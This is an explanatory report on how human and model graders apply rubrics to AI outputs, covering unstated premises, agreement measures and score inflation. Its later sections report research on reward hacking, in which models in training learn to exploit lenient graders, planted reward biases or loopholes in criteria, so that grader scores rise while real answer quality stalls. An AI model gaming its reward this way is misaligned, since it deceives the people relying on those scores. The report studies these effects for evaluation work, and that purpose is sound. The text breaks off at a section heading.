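# How human and model graders score AI outputs when the rubric leaves premises unstated

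## What does a rubric leave unstated, and how does grading work?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. The method comes from education, and AI developers have adopted it for outputs that no program can check automatically, such as medical advice or legal memos. A rubric breaks the vague question "is this any good?" into smaller ones, such as whether the answer names the right statute or warns about a deadline. The grader applying the rubric may be a person or another language model.

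A score depends on the answer and on assumptions that are not stated in the rubric, called *implicit premises*. For example, a grader may have to assume how short an answer must be to count as "concise", or whether a hint counts as a statement. Two graders can apply the same rubric to the same answer with equal care and still give different scores because they made different assumptions.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately, and an atomic rubric consists of small propositions that are each true or false of the answer. The survey finds that recent benchmarks mostly use analytic and atomic designs.

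### Where rubric grading is in use

Researchers use rubrics to measure models and to train them. For measurement, Chen and colleagues list 28 representative benchmarks, from law and medicine to slide presentations and audio editing. The best known is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Among newer benchmarks, *MBABench-2.0* (2026) uses 129 criteria, 36 of which apply only to some tasks, to test how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) fits its rubrics to individual patients.

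Rubrics have more recently been used in training, where the stakes are higher. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric score as that reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each medical or scientific question, and a second model graded every answer against a rubric specific to that question. On HealthBench, the best version beat training on a 1-to-10 rating alone by up to 31% in relative terms. Part of that gain could come from learning the grader's habits, since the same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores. A smaller gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test is harder to explain this way.

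Work from the second half of 2026 treats the setup as routine. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) starts with a weighted rubric score as its reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) involve subject-matter experts in the rubrics that train AI agents.

### Criteria and weights

A criterion is one item of a rubric, and most criteria have a weight, a number for how much the item matters. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 questions in law and finance, is a careful example. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question and gave each criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and +10, excluding zero. Positive criteria describe what the answer should contain, such as a definition of the liquidity ratio that states its formula (+10), and negative criteria describe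 what it should not, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

In PRBench, each criterion had to test one thing, most readers had to be able to agree on whether an answer satisfied it, and it had to contain all the information needed for scoring. The last requirement effectively bans implicit premises, and even good criteria fall short of it. Another +10 item asks for at least three numerical early-warning triggers and gives some examples in brackets, but a grader still has to decide what else qualifies as a trigger.

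*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric's weights as testable claims about the relative importance of its criteria. It proposes having a panel judge how necessary each criterion is, then checking whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order. If the weights reverse the panel's order, the rubric gives more credit for the less necessary criteria.

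### What a model grader receives and returns

A model grader is a language model given a text prompt to apply a rubric. Papers also call it an LLM judge, a verifier or an autorater. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes its grader's instructions. That grader gets the user's question with any earlier conversation, the answer, and the numbered criteria. For each criterion, it returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false.

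The instructions also contain reading rules, and these deserve attention because they affect every score:

- If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them.
- If a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer need not cover every example. A criterion on ways to save electricity that lists three of them is met by an answer with only one.
- For a negative criterion, "true" means that the fault is present. A concise answer therefore gets "false" on "is overly verbose".

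The rubric itself includes none of this. A grader without the second rule could fail an answer that a grader with it would pass. The instructions also don't cover content that an answer only implies. One recurring grader error that Mahmoud and colleagues identified was treating implicit content as explicit.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that sends each criterion to the grader in a separate call, so that the grader's impression of one doesn't affect the next. It is unclear whether this matters much. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded each criterion in isolation on medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Autorubric also lets the grader return a third verdict, "cannot assess", instead of guessing. Graders must give a reason for every verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these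 reasons are rationalisations after the fact, which means they can omit a premise the grader relied on.

Instead of scoring one answer at a time, a grader can compare two and choose the better one. This removes some gaps, since a grader can see which answer is shorter without a cut-off for "concise", but the grader must still decide how to weigh brevity against completeness. Comparison can work much better than rubric scoring. On JudgmentBench, a set of expert legal tasks, Chen and colleagues report that rubric scores recovered the quality ranking with a rank correlation of only 0.150, against 0.908 for pairwise comparison (1 would be a perfect match). That is only one benchmark, and quality in legal work is notoriously hard to itemise. Rubrics do seem to help when a grader must score answers singly. Gunjal and colleagues found that graders of every size they tried were better at scoring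 a practitioner-approved answer above its rival when they had the rubric. However, the rivals were deliberately altered copies, which are probably easier to tell apart from the approved answers than two honest attempts would be from each other.

### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is the weight of the criteria the answer satisfies, divided by the total weight. For a negative criterion, "satisfies" means "avoids". In symbols, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds of the answer and 0 if not. Then

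$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, m_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-m_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula as their training reward.

In an invented example, a parent writes that her son has a fever and asks what to do. The rubric has three criteria: "explains how to work out the right dose" (weight 5), "says when to seek urgent care" (weight 3) and "is concise" (weight 2). The answer explains the dose and is short, but its only advice on urgent care is "act if he gets worse".

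A strict grader marks the first and third criteria as met and the second as not met, for a score of (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A lenient grader takes "act if he gets worse" to mean "get medical help if he gets worse", marks all three as met, and gives a score of 1.0. The rubric doesn't rule out either reading.

Other scoring rules would also change the score. The cancer-care rubrics allow half credit on some dimensions, and half credit here would give 0.85. A grader with a "cannot assess" option might use it on the urgent-care criterion. The score would then be 0.7 if the software is set to count that verdict as zero, or 1.0 if it is set to drop the criterion and divide by the remaining weight. Rao and Callison-Burch dropped such criteria by default in their own benchmark runs.

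Negative weights bring in one more choice. Many benchmarks divide by the positive weight alone and subtract penalties from the top. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of AI agents that revise research reports, scores this way, and its scores can fall below zero. Akyürek and colleagues use this version for their headline results. For comparing categories of criteria they switch to a second version, which is algebraically the same as the formula above. Suppose the fever rubric had a fourth criterion, "recommends leftover antibiotics", with weight −5:

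| Answer | Divided by total absolute weight | Divided by positive weight only |
|---|---|---|
| Meets dose and concision, no antibiotics advice | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Meets dose and concision, gives antibiotics advice | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Meets no positive criterion, no antibiotics advice | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The last row is unusual because, under the first formula, an answer earns a third of the marks just for not doing harm. A reader who sees "0.7" in two papers should check which divisor each paper used before comparing the scores.

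### Five kinds of implicit premise

The fever rubric has only three criteria, but it leaves at least five kinds of things unstated. The classification below is this report's own, though parts of it have counterparts in the literature.

A *meaning premise* is an unstated reading of a word or threshold in a criterion. If the criterion is "concise" and the fever answer runs to 180 words, a grader who has a text message in mind will fail it, while one who has a hospital leaflet in mind will pass it. Rao and Callison-Burch had a model grader classify the length of 100 chatbot answers and compared the results with reference labels, which are the judgments researchers use to check a grader. The grader caught 70% of the answers labelled as too brief but only 14% of those labelled as too long. It may be bad at noticing padding, or it could equally be that the grader and whoever set the labels used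 different cutoffs for length. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

The dose criterion relies on a *context premise*, an unstated fact about the user, place or task that a criterion takes for granted. The right dose depends on the child and the medicine, and the parent has named neither, so it is unclear whether the answer should ask for these details or explain a general method. The rubric's author presumably had a situation in mind, and the grader has to reconstruct it. In law the missing fact is often the country. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction in the question, partly to make the criteria less subjective.

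How a grader scores "Act if he gets worse" depends on an *inference premise*, an unstated rule about whether implied content counts as present. Here, that premise raised the score from 0.7 to 1.0. A lenient grader might defend the higher score by arguing that any parent would understand the hint. A strict grader can reply that the criterion requires the response to say *when* to seek urgent care, and a worried parent can't tell from "worse" what to look for. A separate question is whether the lenient grader is recovering a premise that the rubric supports or adding a new one.

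Weights don't settle every conflict between criteria. One answer to a question about fever might explain the dose at great length but omit urgent care, while another is short and clear about urgent care but doesn't mention the dose. If the first earns 5 points and the second earns 3 + 2, both score 0.5. Anyone who must pick the better answer then needs a *trade-off premise*, an unstated rule for deciding when criteria favour different answers. A paediatrician might well say that the urgent-care warning comes before everything else, in which case the weights of 5 and 3 were wrong. Some systems leave these trade-offs to the grader. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave the grader all the criteria, labelled by importance, and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall, but its rating doesn't show how the grader weighed one criterion against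 another.

The final unstated assumption, the *coverage premise*, is that the listed criteria are all that matters. Without a fourth criterion about antibiotics, an answer could meet all three items, also recommend leftover antibiotics, and score a perfect 1.0. The PRBench rules required each rubric to cover every aspect of a perfect response. That aim is sensible but probably unreachable because, as *Eat Your Precision* (2026) explains, a rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain but not all the ways an answer can go wrong. Rubrics therefore tend to have many items about what to include and few about what to avoid.

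### Measuring agreement between graders

If graders fill a rubric's gaps differently, their verdicts should diverge. Researchers measure that divergence in two main ways. One is *percent agreement*, the share of judgments on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but often overstates how consistent the graders are.

Suppose two graders each make the same 100 judgments. Both say "met" on 70 and both say "not met" on 10. They split on the other 20, ten in each direction. Percent agreement is (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80, which sounds good. But each grader said "met" 80 times out of 100. Two graders who handed out verdicts at random at that rate would both say "met" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both say "not met" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree 68% of the time without reading a word. *Chance-corrected agreement* asks how much of the remaining room the graders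 actually covered. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure for two graders, is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.375 is a good deal less comforting than 80%.

Pairs of graders with similar raw agreement can have quite different kappas. Rao and Callison-Burch had two model graders judge AI-written research reports against 931 criteria. The graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, slightly less than the invented pair, yet their kappa was 0.53. That implies chance agreement of about 0.54, lower than for the invented pair because the verdicts were less lopsided.

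Human experts have this problem too. On 101 PRBench tasks, Akyürek and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.589 between two experts who applied the same criteria to the same answers. Three model graders had average kappas between 0.535 and 0.605 with those experts, so the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Yet separate experts who reviewed the criteria endorsed 93.9% of them. That raw percentage isn't directly comparable to kappa, which is corrected for chance, but the results suggest that an expert can find a criterion accurate and relevant and still apply it differently from a colleague.

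Krippendorff's alpha extends the same kind of correction to any number of graders and works even when some of them skipped some judgments. On a graded scale, it can also treat small differences between scores as less serious disagreements than large ones.

Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. Two graders who both accept "act if he gets worse" agree completely on the fever answer, perhaps only because they share the same unstated premise. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested how far agreement and soundness can diverge. They had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and a second model confirm which of the high-scoring answers were real exploits. The attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time with the original criteria and 36.0% after the researchers reworded the criteria to close loopholes. Agreement among three model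 graders, measured by alpha, barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519, so it would not have revealed the improvement on its own.

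## When does a grader recover a missing premise, and when does it add one?

An *enthymeme* is an argument with an unstated premise. In Aristotle's example, a speaker who wants to show that the athlete Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize only has to say that he won at the Olympics, because every listener knows that Olympic winners receive crowns. Most real arguments leave something out in this way. Hitchcock reports in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* that fewer than 10% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and radio phone-ins had a conclusion that followed logically from the stated premises.

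A grader's verdict has the same structure. The lenient verdict on the fever answer looks like this when written out:

- **Criterion:** the answer says when to seek urgent care.
- **Answer:** "act if he gets worse".
- **Unstated premise:** telling a parent to act if her child gets worse amounts to telling her when to seek urgent care.
- **Verdict:** met.

When a grader fills in a missing premise, the verdict is only as good as that premise. A grader *recovers* a premise when the task, the rubric or shared knowledge supports it, and *adds* one when nothing available to the grader supports it over the alternatives. Graders may not notice which they are doing. Hitchcock points out that people who leave a premise unstated in their reasoning have no sense of having skipped anything, even when they are reasoning alone.

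### Used and needed assumptions

In 1982, the philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished between used and needed assumptions. Burke explains in *Unstated Premises* (1985) that a *used* assumption is an unstated reason that a person actually relied on, while a *needed* assumption is one that the conclusion requires if the argument is to be any good.

Ennis treated a used assumption as the unstated belief that best explains what a person said, given what we know about them and their situation. The same approach works for graders. A model grader's stated reason is weak evidence, since it may be a rationalisation, but changing the answer can give better evidence. If the grader still passes the fever answer after we change "act if he gets worse" to "keep an eye on him", its verdict probably didn't depend on what "act" means.

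Needed assumptions are harder to pin down because infinitely many premises would make any conclusion follow. Ennis advised choosing the most plausible one and being "as generous as possible". Burke objects that the most plausible candidate is always the logically weakest one, which is "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion". In grading, that premise would be "if an answer contains 'act if he gets worse', it meets the urgent-care criterion". It makes the verdict follow only by repeating it, and a grader could defend any verdict in the same way.

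In 1985, Hitchcock proposed looking for the most general premise that is plausible in context. His example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. A very broad premise would be that anything no more dangerous than a legal activity should be legal. That would also legalise driving without a seat belt, because hang gliding is legal and at least as dangerous. Restricting the premise to recreational drugs is fairer. Hitchcock now sees such generalisations as rules that license the step from premises to conclusion, rather than as missing premises.

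In response to a similar proposal by Thomas Schwartz, Burke argues that a more general premise doesn't make an argument any stronger. He is probably right about arguments, but scores are for comparing answers, so any rule that lets one answer pass has to apply to the others too. In the fever case, the rule would be something like "any advice to act if an illness worsens tells the reader when to seek urgent care". Stated generally, it looks doubtful, because it would also pass an answer that told the parent to give a second dose if the fever got worse.

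### Why charity can mislead a grader

Ennis's generosity is a form of the *principle of charity*, the advice to interpret what people say in the way that makes the most sense. Charity is sound when interpreting a speaker. Helgesson (2002), in *What Is Implicit?*, repeats the philosopher Paul Grice's example of a driver who asks where to get petrol and is told there is a garage around the corner. The driver can reasonably assume that the garage is open, since mentioning it would otherwise be pointless. The driver can also ask. When the speaker isn't available, readers must decide for themselves "whether to credit them with the claim", according to teaching notes from the University of Idaho.

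A grader may give an answer credit for content it leaves out, but the person who needs that content is someone else. Suppose a parent asks about her son's fever because she doesn't know when it becomes dangerous. A physician grading the answer does know, and has just read a criterion describing what to look for. On reading "Act if he gets worse", the physician may immediately think of laboured breathing or a stiff neck, but the parent won't learn either sign from the answer. If the physician gives credit for them, the score measures the physician's knowledge as well as the answer.

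Burke distinguishes two reasons to look for unstated premises: to identify the argument somebody intended, and to find out whether the stated premises could support a good argument. Grading is a third task, in which the grader judges what the answer gave its reader. Interpreting the answer as charitably as possible is a mistake in this task, and it favours vague answers over precise ones. For example, an answer that tells a parent to call a doctor only if a fever goes above 42°C is plainly wrong, but if the answer says "if the fever gets too high", a charitable grader can fill in the right number.

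However, grading with no charity at all would be absurd. Helgesson borrows an example from the philosopher Kent Bach, in which a boy cuts his finger and his mother tells him, "You're not going to die." She means that he won't die from the cut. A grader who read her literally would have to mark her down for saying that he will never die.

### How people fill the same gap

Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, tested how much people differ when they supply missing premises. They hired three annotators and gave each the same 500 pairs of claims from debates about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each pair contained a sentence from a user's post and a more general claim that earlier annotators had matched to it. The three annotators wrote the premises that would connect the two, without further guidance.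 They could decline if they thought the claims didn't match.

The three annotators wrote an average of 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per gap, and their premises shared only about 32% of their words. That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, since people can express the same idea in different words. Declining a pair is closer to what graders do, because it resembles a verdict of "not met". Given the same pairs, one annotator declined 1.2%, another 3.6% and the third 14.5%, so the strictest declined about twelve times as many as the most lenient.

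A reader determined to connect two statements can add implausible premises to do it, as happened with one of the pairs. A user had joked that marijuana would bring a few hours of joy, then paranoia, then a third world war. The matched claim was that legalising marijuana causes crime. One annotator connected them with six premises, including "Paranoia causes war" and "Aggression is a crime". Another used a single premise, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. Few people would accept the first annotator's premises on their own, and the annotator may not have believed them either.

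The choice of premises also affected later results. Boltužić and Šnajder built a program that matched posts to general claims by textual similarity, with the annotators' premises added to the claims. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 47.4 out of 100 with the first annotator's premises but 34.0 and 32.9 with the other two sets.

Online debates are messier than most rubrics, and people asked to fill gaps probably fill more of them than a grader would. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that they couldn't recover the premises the original writers had in mind, so their study can't establish which annotator was right. Anyone comparing two graders without access to the rubric's author has the same problem.

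### A test for supported verdicts

Since careful readers fill gaps differently, it helps to check whether a verdict depends on how the grader filled them. Ennis, Burke and Hitchcock were writing about arguments, but their ideas suggest a test for grading:

1. Write out the verdict as an argument and state the missing premise as a general rule that doesn't mention this particular answer.
2. List the readings of the criterion that the rubric permits. A permitted reading fits the criterion's wording, the rest of the rubric, the user's question and the grader's instructions, and a competent person in the field could hold it.
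3. Apply each reading to the answer.
4. Call the verdict *supported* only if every reading gives the same result.

In symbols, let $R$ be the set of permitted readings and let $v_r(a)$ be the verdict on answer $a$ under reading $r$. The verdict is supported if

$$v_r(a) = v_{r'}(a) \quad \text{for all } r, r' \in R$$

In the fever example, "says when to seek urgent care" can be read as requiring only a general instruction to get help if the child gets worse, or as requiring specific warning signs. The answer arguably passes on the first reading and clearly fails on the second, so neither "met" nor "not met" is supported. When criteria are weighted, scoring the answer under each permitted reading gives a range of possible scores.

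Helgesson rejects the view that each reader decides what is implicit in a text, because it would make valid criticism impossible. An author could answer any objection by telling the critic to interpret the text differently. A similar problem would arise if each grader chose a reading. Helgesson adds that when several interpretations are equally good, a reader has no grounds for choosing between them, which is why the test gives no verdict in such cases.

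The weak point of the test is step 2. Almost no verdict will be supported if the list includes every imaginable reading, and every verdict will be supported if it includes only the grader's own. It is therefore better for someone other than the grader to write the list, preferably before seeing any answers.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a criterion requires the answer to name paracetamol, and the answer recommends acetaminophen. These are two names for the same drug, so a grader can mark the criterion as met unless the task makes the name itself important, for example because a parent has to find it on a British label. "A fever reducer" would not be enough, because ibuprofen is one too. Accepting it would be what Mahmoud and colleagues call *concept substitution*, where a grader treats a related but distinct concept as equivalent.

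Suppose a client asks a legal question, and the criterion is "states that the claim is out of time". The answer explains that the deadline is six years and that the breach happened ten years ago, but doesn't say that the claim is out of time. Any lawyer would draw that conclusion, so a grader could pass the answer for conveying it, or fail the answer on the grounds that "states" means spelling it out. The intended reader matters because, as Helgesson notes, what an utterance implies can vary from one group to another. The stricter reading would be hard to defend if another lawyer had asked the question, but a client may well need to be told the conclusion.

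A grader adds a premise by crediting an answer with a fact that the grader knows but the answer omits. For example, the criterion is "warns that liquid paracetamol comes in different strengths", and the answer tells the parent to follow the label. The grader knows about the different strengths and can see why following the label would deal with them. However, the answer doesn't state the warning, and nothing in it implies the warning, which supports a mark of "not met".

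Graders can still use their knowledge to check what an answer does contain, and some criteria require this. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call these criteria *presupposing* in *QUBRIC*, which presents a method for designing training questions and rubrics together. One example requires a "scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes. A *constitutive* criterion puts the knowledge in the rubric, for example by requiring the answer to explain that water expands because of hydrogen bonding, so the grader only has to check that the explanation is there. Four model graders agreed with a reference model at an average kappa of 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. Lower agreement on presupposing criteria makes sense, but only 59 of the 5,386 items were presupposing, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

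Suppose the criterion is "gives a dose suitable for the child's age", but the parent never mentioned an age, and the answer gives the correct dose for a six-year-old. The rubric writer may have imagined a six-year-old, or a good answer may need to ask for the age or list doses for several ages. The answer passes under the first reading and fails under the others, so the grader can't justify either verdict. More careful grading won't solve this because the missing age belongs in the question.

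Zhang and colleagues illustrate a good and a bad way to supply missing context. Their original question asked, in broken English, what testosterone level is safe for men. One rewrite asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, which the user had never mentioned. On each of the six criteria written for that version, all four sample answers got the same verdict, so the criteria couldn't separate better answers from worse ones. Another rewrite described a sports medicine consultant reviewing a powerlifter with a specific blood test result, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the answers. Both rewrites added context, but only the second gave the answering model enough information to work with.

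### Two written rules on inference

A rubric or a grader's instructions can settle some of these cases in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' grading prompt, the model must score concepts instead of exact terms, so "SA/V ratio" satisfies a criterion about the surface-area-to-volume ratio. Under the same prompt, an answer gets credit for a concept that it states or that is "directly implied", but not for one that requires the grader to "fill gaps".

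This rule gives the same verdicts on acetaminophen and on the different strengths of paracetamol. The legal answer probably passes too, since its conclusion takes only one short inference. The rule doesn't help with the child's age, where the answer contains a dose and the missing premise is a fact about the user.

Mahmoud and colleagues' grading template takes a narrower approach, with a written rule that an answer need not cover every listed example. This is better than leaving the assumption unstated, but the rule depends on particular words such as "including". Suppose a physician writes "says when to seek urgent care, including for a rash that does not fade under pressure". The physician may well have meant that mentioning the rash is essential, but under the template an answer could leave it out and still pass.

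The template has no rule for implied content, which also complicates one of the study's findings. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same template to the grader used in training and to three stronger reference models. Sometimes the training grader gave credit for a claim it had inferred from context, and none of the reference models did. The study treats these cases as failures by the training grader. That is fair if the template allows credit only for explicit claims, but nothing in it establishes this. The three reference models came from different companies and all applied this strict reading, which is some evidence that it is the natural one.

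### Is "directly implied" precise enough?

One weakness of Zhang and colleagues' rule is that "directly implied" also needs interpreting. Almost any inference that falls short of strict logic has some gap, so a strict grader and a lenient one could both claim to follow the rule.

Their results give this objection some support. Human annotators checked the verdicts of five model graders on 100 samples. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. If the graders all used this prompt, which seems likely, its wording allowed them to differ widely in strictness. But the errors may not have involved implied content. The annotators could also see the models' verdicts and reasoning, which may have influenced them.

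One reply is to define "directly implied" more precisely, using a test that Helgesson takes from Grice. If a speaker could deny some content without contradicting themselves, their words only suggest it. "Act if he gets worse, but I don't mean that you should call a doctor" is odd but consistent, so "Act if he gets worse" only suggests calling a doctor. But suppose an answer tells the parent to leave at least four hours between doses and notes that she gave the last one two hours ago. The answer would contradict itself if it then denied that another dose now would be too early. A rubric could count content as directly implied only when denying it would create such a contradiction.

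That definition would probably make graders more consistent, but it is strict. The legal answer would fail, because its author could add, without contradiction, that an exception might extend the deadline. The definition would also exclude the suggestion that the garage around the corner is open, even though every driver understands it. Strictness seems right for safety warnings, where a reader who misses a hint could come to harm. If the criterion were friendly tone or general helpfulness, many good answers would probably fail.

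Another reply is that a rule can be useful without being precise. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with different graders supplying the rewards and got similar results. On one set of difficult prompts, the model scored 68.6 before this training, 71.2 after training with Qwen3-235B as the grader, and 70.4 after training with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the annotators' check, Qwen3-235B had erred mostly towards leniency and Sonnet 4.6 mostly towards strictness. This difference may have mattered little because the training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, which reduces the effect of a grader being lenient towards all of them. A benchmark that reports absolute scores doesn't make this comparison, so a model could gain or lose points simply because a different grader decided what counts as "directly implied".

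## How do graders' guesses and a rubric's omissions inflate scores?

Graders score answers too high when they fill gaps generously or when their rubric omits the ways an answer can go wrong. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried to measure these two problems separately. They were studying *reward hacking*, in which a model in training raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward was meant to measure.

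They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question without seeing the rubric, and a grader scored them. The two runs in each subject differed only in the grader, with one using a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

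A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but had no influence on training. Any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's score comes from how they applied the criteria. To look for omissions in the rubrics, the researchers also had the panel compare answers without a rubric.

### Measuring false credit

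Mahmoud and colleagues first tested several graders on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 questions per subject, using the panel's majority verdict as the reference. A grader gives *false credit* when it marks a criterion as met but the panel's majority marked it as unmet, and *missed credit* is the reverse. All figures below are percentages, and the inflation columns are calculated from the other two.

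| Grader | Medicine: false credit | Medicine: missed credit | Medicine: inflation | Science: false credit | Science: missed credit | Science: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 1.5 | 29.5 |

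The study calls these false-positive and false-negative rates, terms that usually mean shares of the criteria that the reference failed or passed. Here, agreement, false credit and missed credit add up to 100 for each grader, so they must be shares of all verdicts. This makes the inflation easy to calculate. A grader's pass rate is the share of criteria that both it and the reference pass, plus its false credit. The reference's pass rate is the same shared part plus the missed credit. Subtracting one from the other gives

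$$\text{inflation of the pass rate} = \text{false credit} - \text{missed credit}$$

For GPT-4o-mini in science, that is 19.8 − 4.4 = 15.4 percentage points. A score would rise by the same amount if all criteria had equal weight.

The figures also understate how often the graders pass criteria they should fail, because they are shares of all verdicts. In science, the panel gave the untrained model about 30% of the available weight. If roughly 70% of the criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini passed about 28% of those it should have failed (19.8 / 70).

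A grader can have low inflation and still be inaccurate. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest inflation in medicine even though it made more mistakes than GPT-5, because the credit it wrongly gave and the credit it wrongly withheld nearly cancelled out. This helps when averaging benchmark scores, but much less in training, where a model can learn to write the kinds of answer that get false credit.

### How training amplifies false credit

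*MetaRubric* (2026) points out that false credit can change which answer the model learns from, because the training method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. The fever rubric has weights of 5 for the dose, 3 for urgent care and 2 for concision. Suppose the model writes two answers that both explain the dose. One lists specific warning signs but is too long, so it scores 0.8. The other is short but says only "act if he gets worse", so a strict grader gives it 0.7. The average is 0.75, so training favours the answer with the warning signs.

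A lenient grader wrongly gives the vague answer 1.0. This one error raises the average to 0.9, which is above the detailed answer's score, so training now favours the vague answer instead of the detailed one.

To track this over time, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They defined the *exploitation rate* as

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

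A criterion is newly credited if the training grader passes it now but failed it at the previous checkpoint. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the whole panel rejects some of them, with a combined weight of 8, the exploitation rate is 40%.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the trained model (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed nearly the same rise in medicine with the weak grader.

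The rate is a proportion, so it can rise when genuine improvements run out, even if the model isn't getting better at fooling its grader. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Once progress had stopped, a larger share of new credits was bound to be wrong. Either way, the training grader's score kept climbing after the answers had stopped improving, which is what matters to anyone relying on that score.

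Results on HealthBench, with a different grader, were similar. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The study reports a quarter, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%.) The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

The study also proposes a warning sign that needs no panel. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the rubric, collected ten answers per question, and measured how much less likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. This *self-internalization gap* shrinks as the model learns to write what the rubric calls for without being shown it. The gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the same test, showing the untrained model the medical rubrics raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75, about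 twice the best score it reached through training with the weak grader. Its low initial score was apparently due mostly to not knowing what the rubrics required.

### Other evidence that models learn a grader's errors

Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so chance could have affected any single curve. *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, found the same pattern with a different model, Qwen3-8B, and a different reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, kept rising to 72%. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes gave undeserved credit, and missed credit never exceeded 3.1%.

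Constant strictness in the reference grader would lower its whole curve by a fixed amount, so it can't explain why that curve falls while the other rises. However, the grader's errors could change as the answers change, as *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of cause and effect in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted a known bias in the reward by adding a bonus whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, it never learned to do so, perhaps because it so rarely produced the feature by chance. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training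 with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can learn a systematic grading error and get worse as a result. But the biases they studied were cruder than a grader reading "get medical help" into "act if he gets worse", and the experiment doesn't show how often misread criteria have this effect.

### What the graders got wrong

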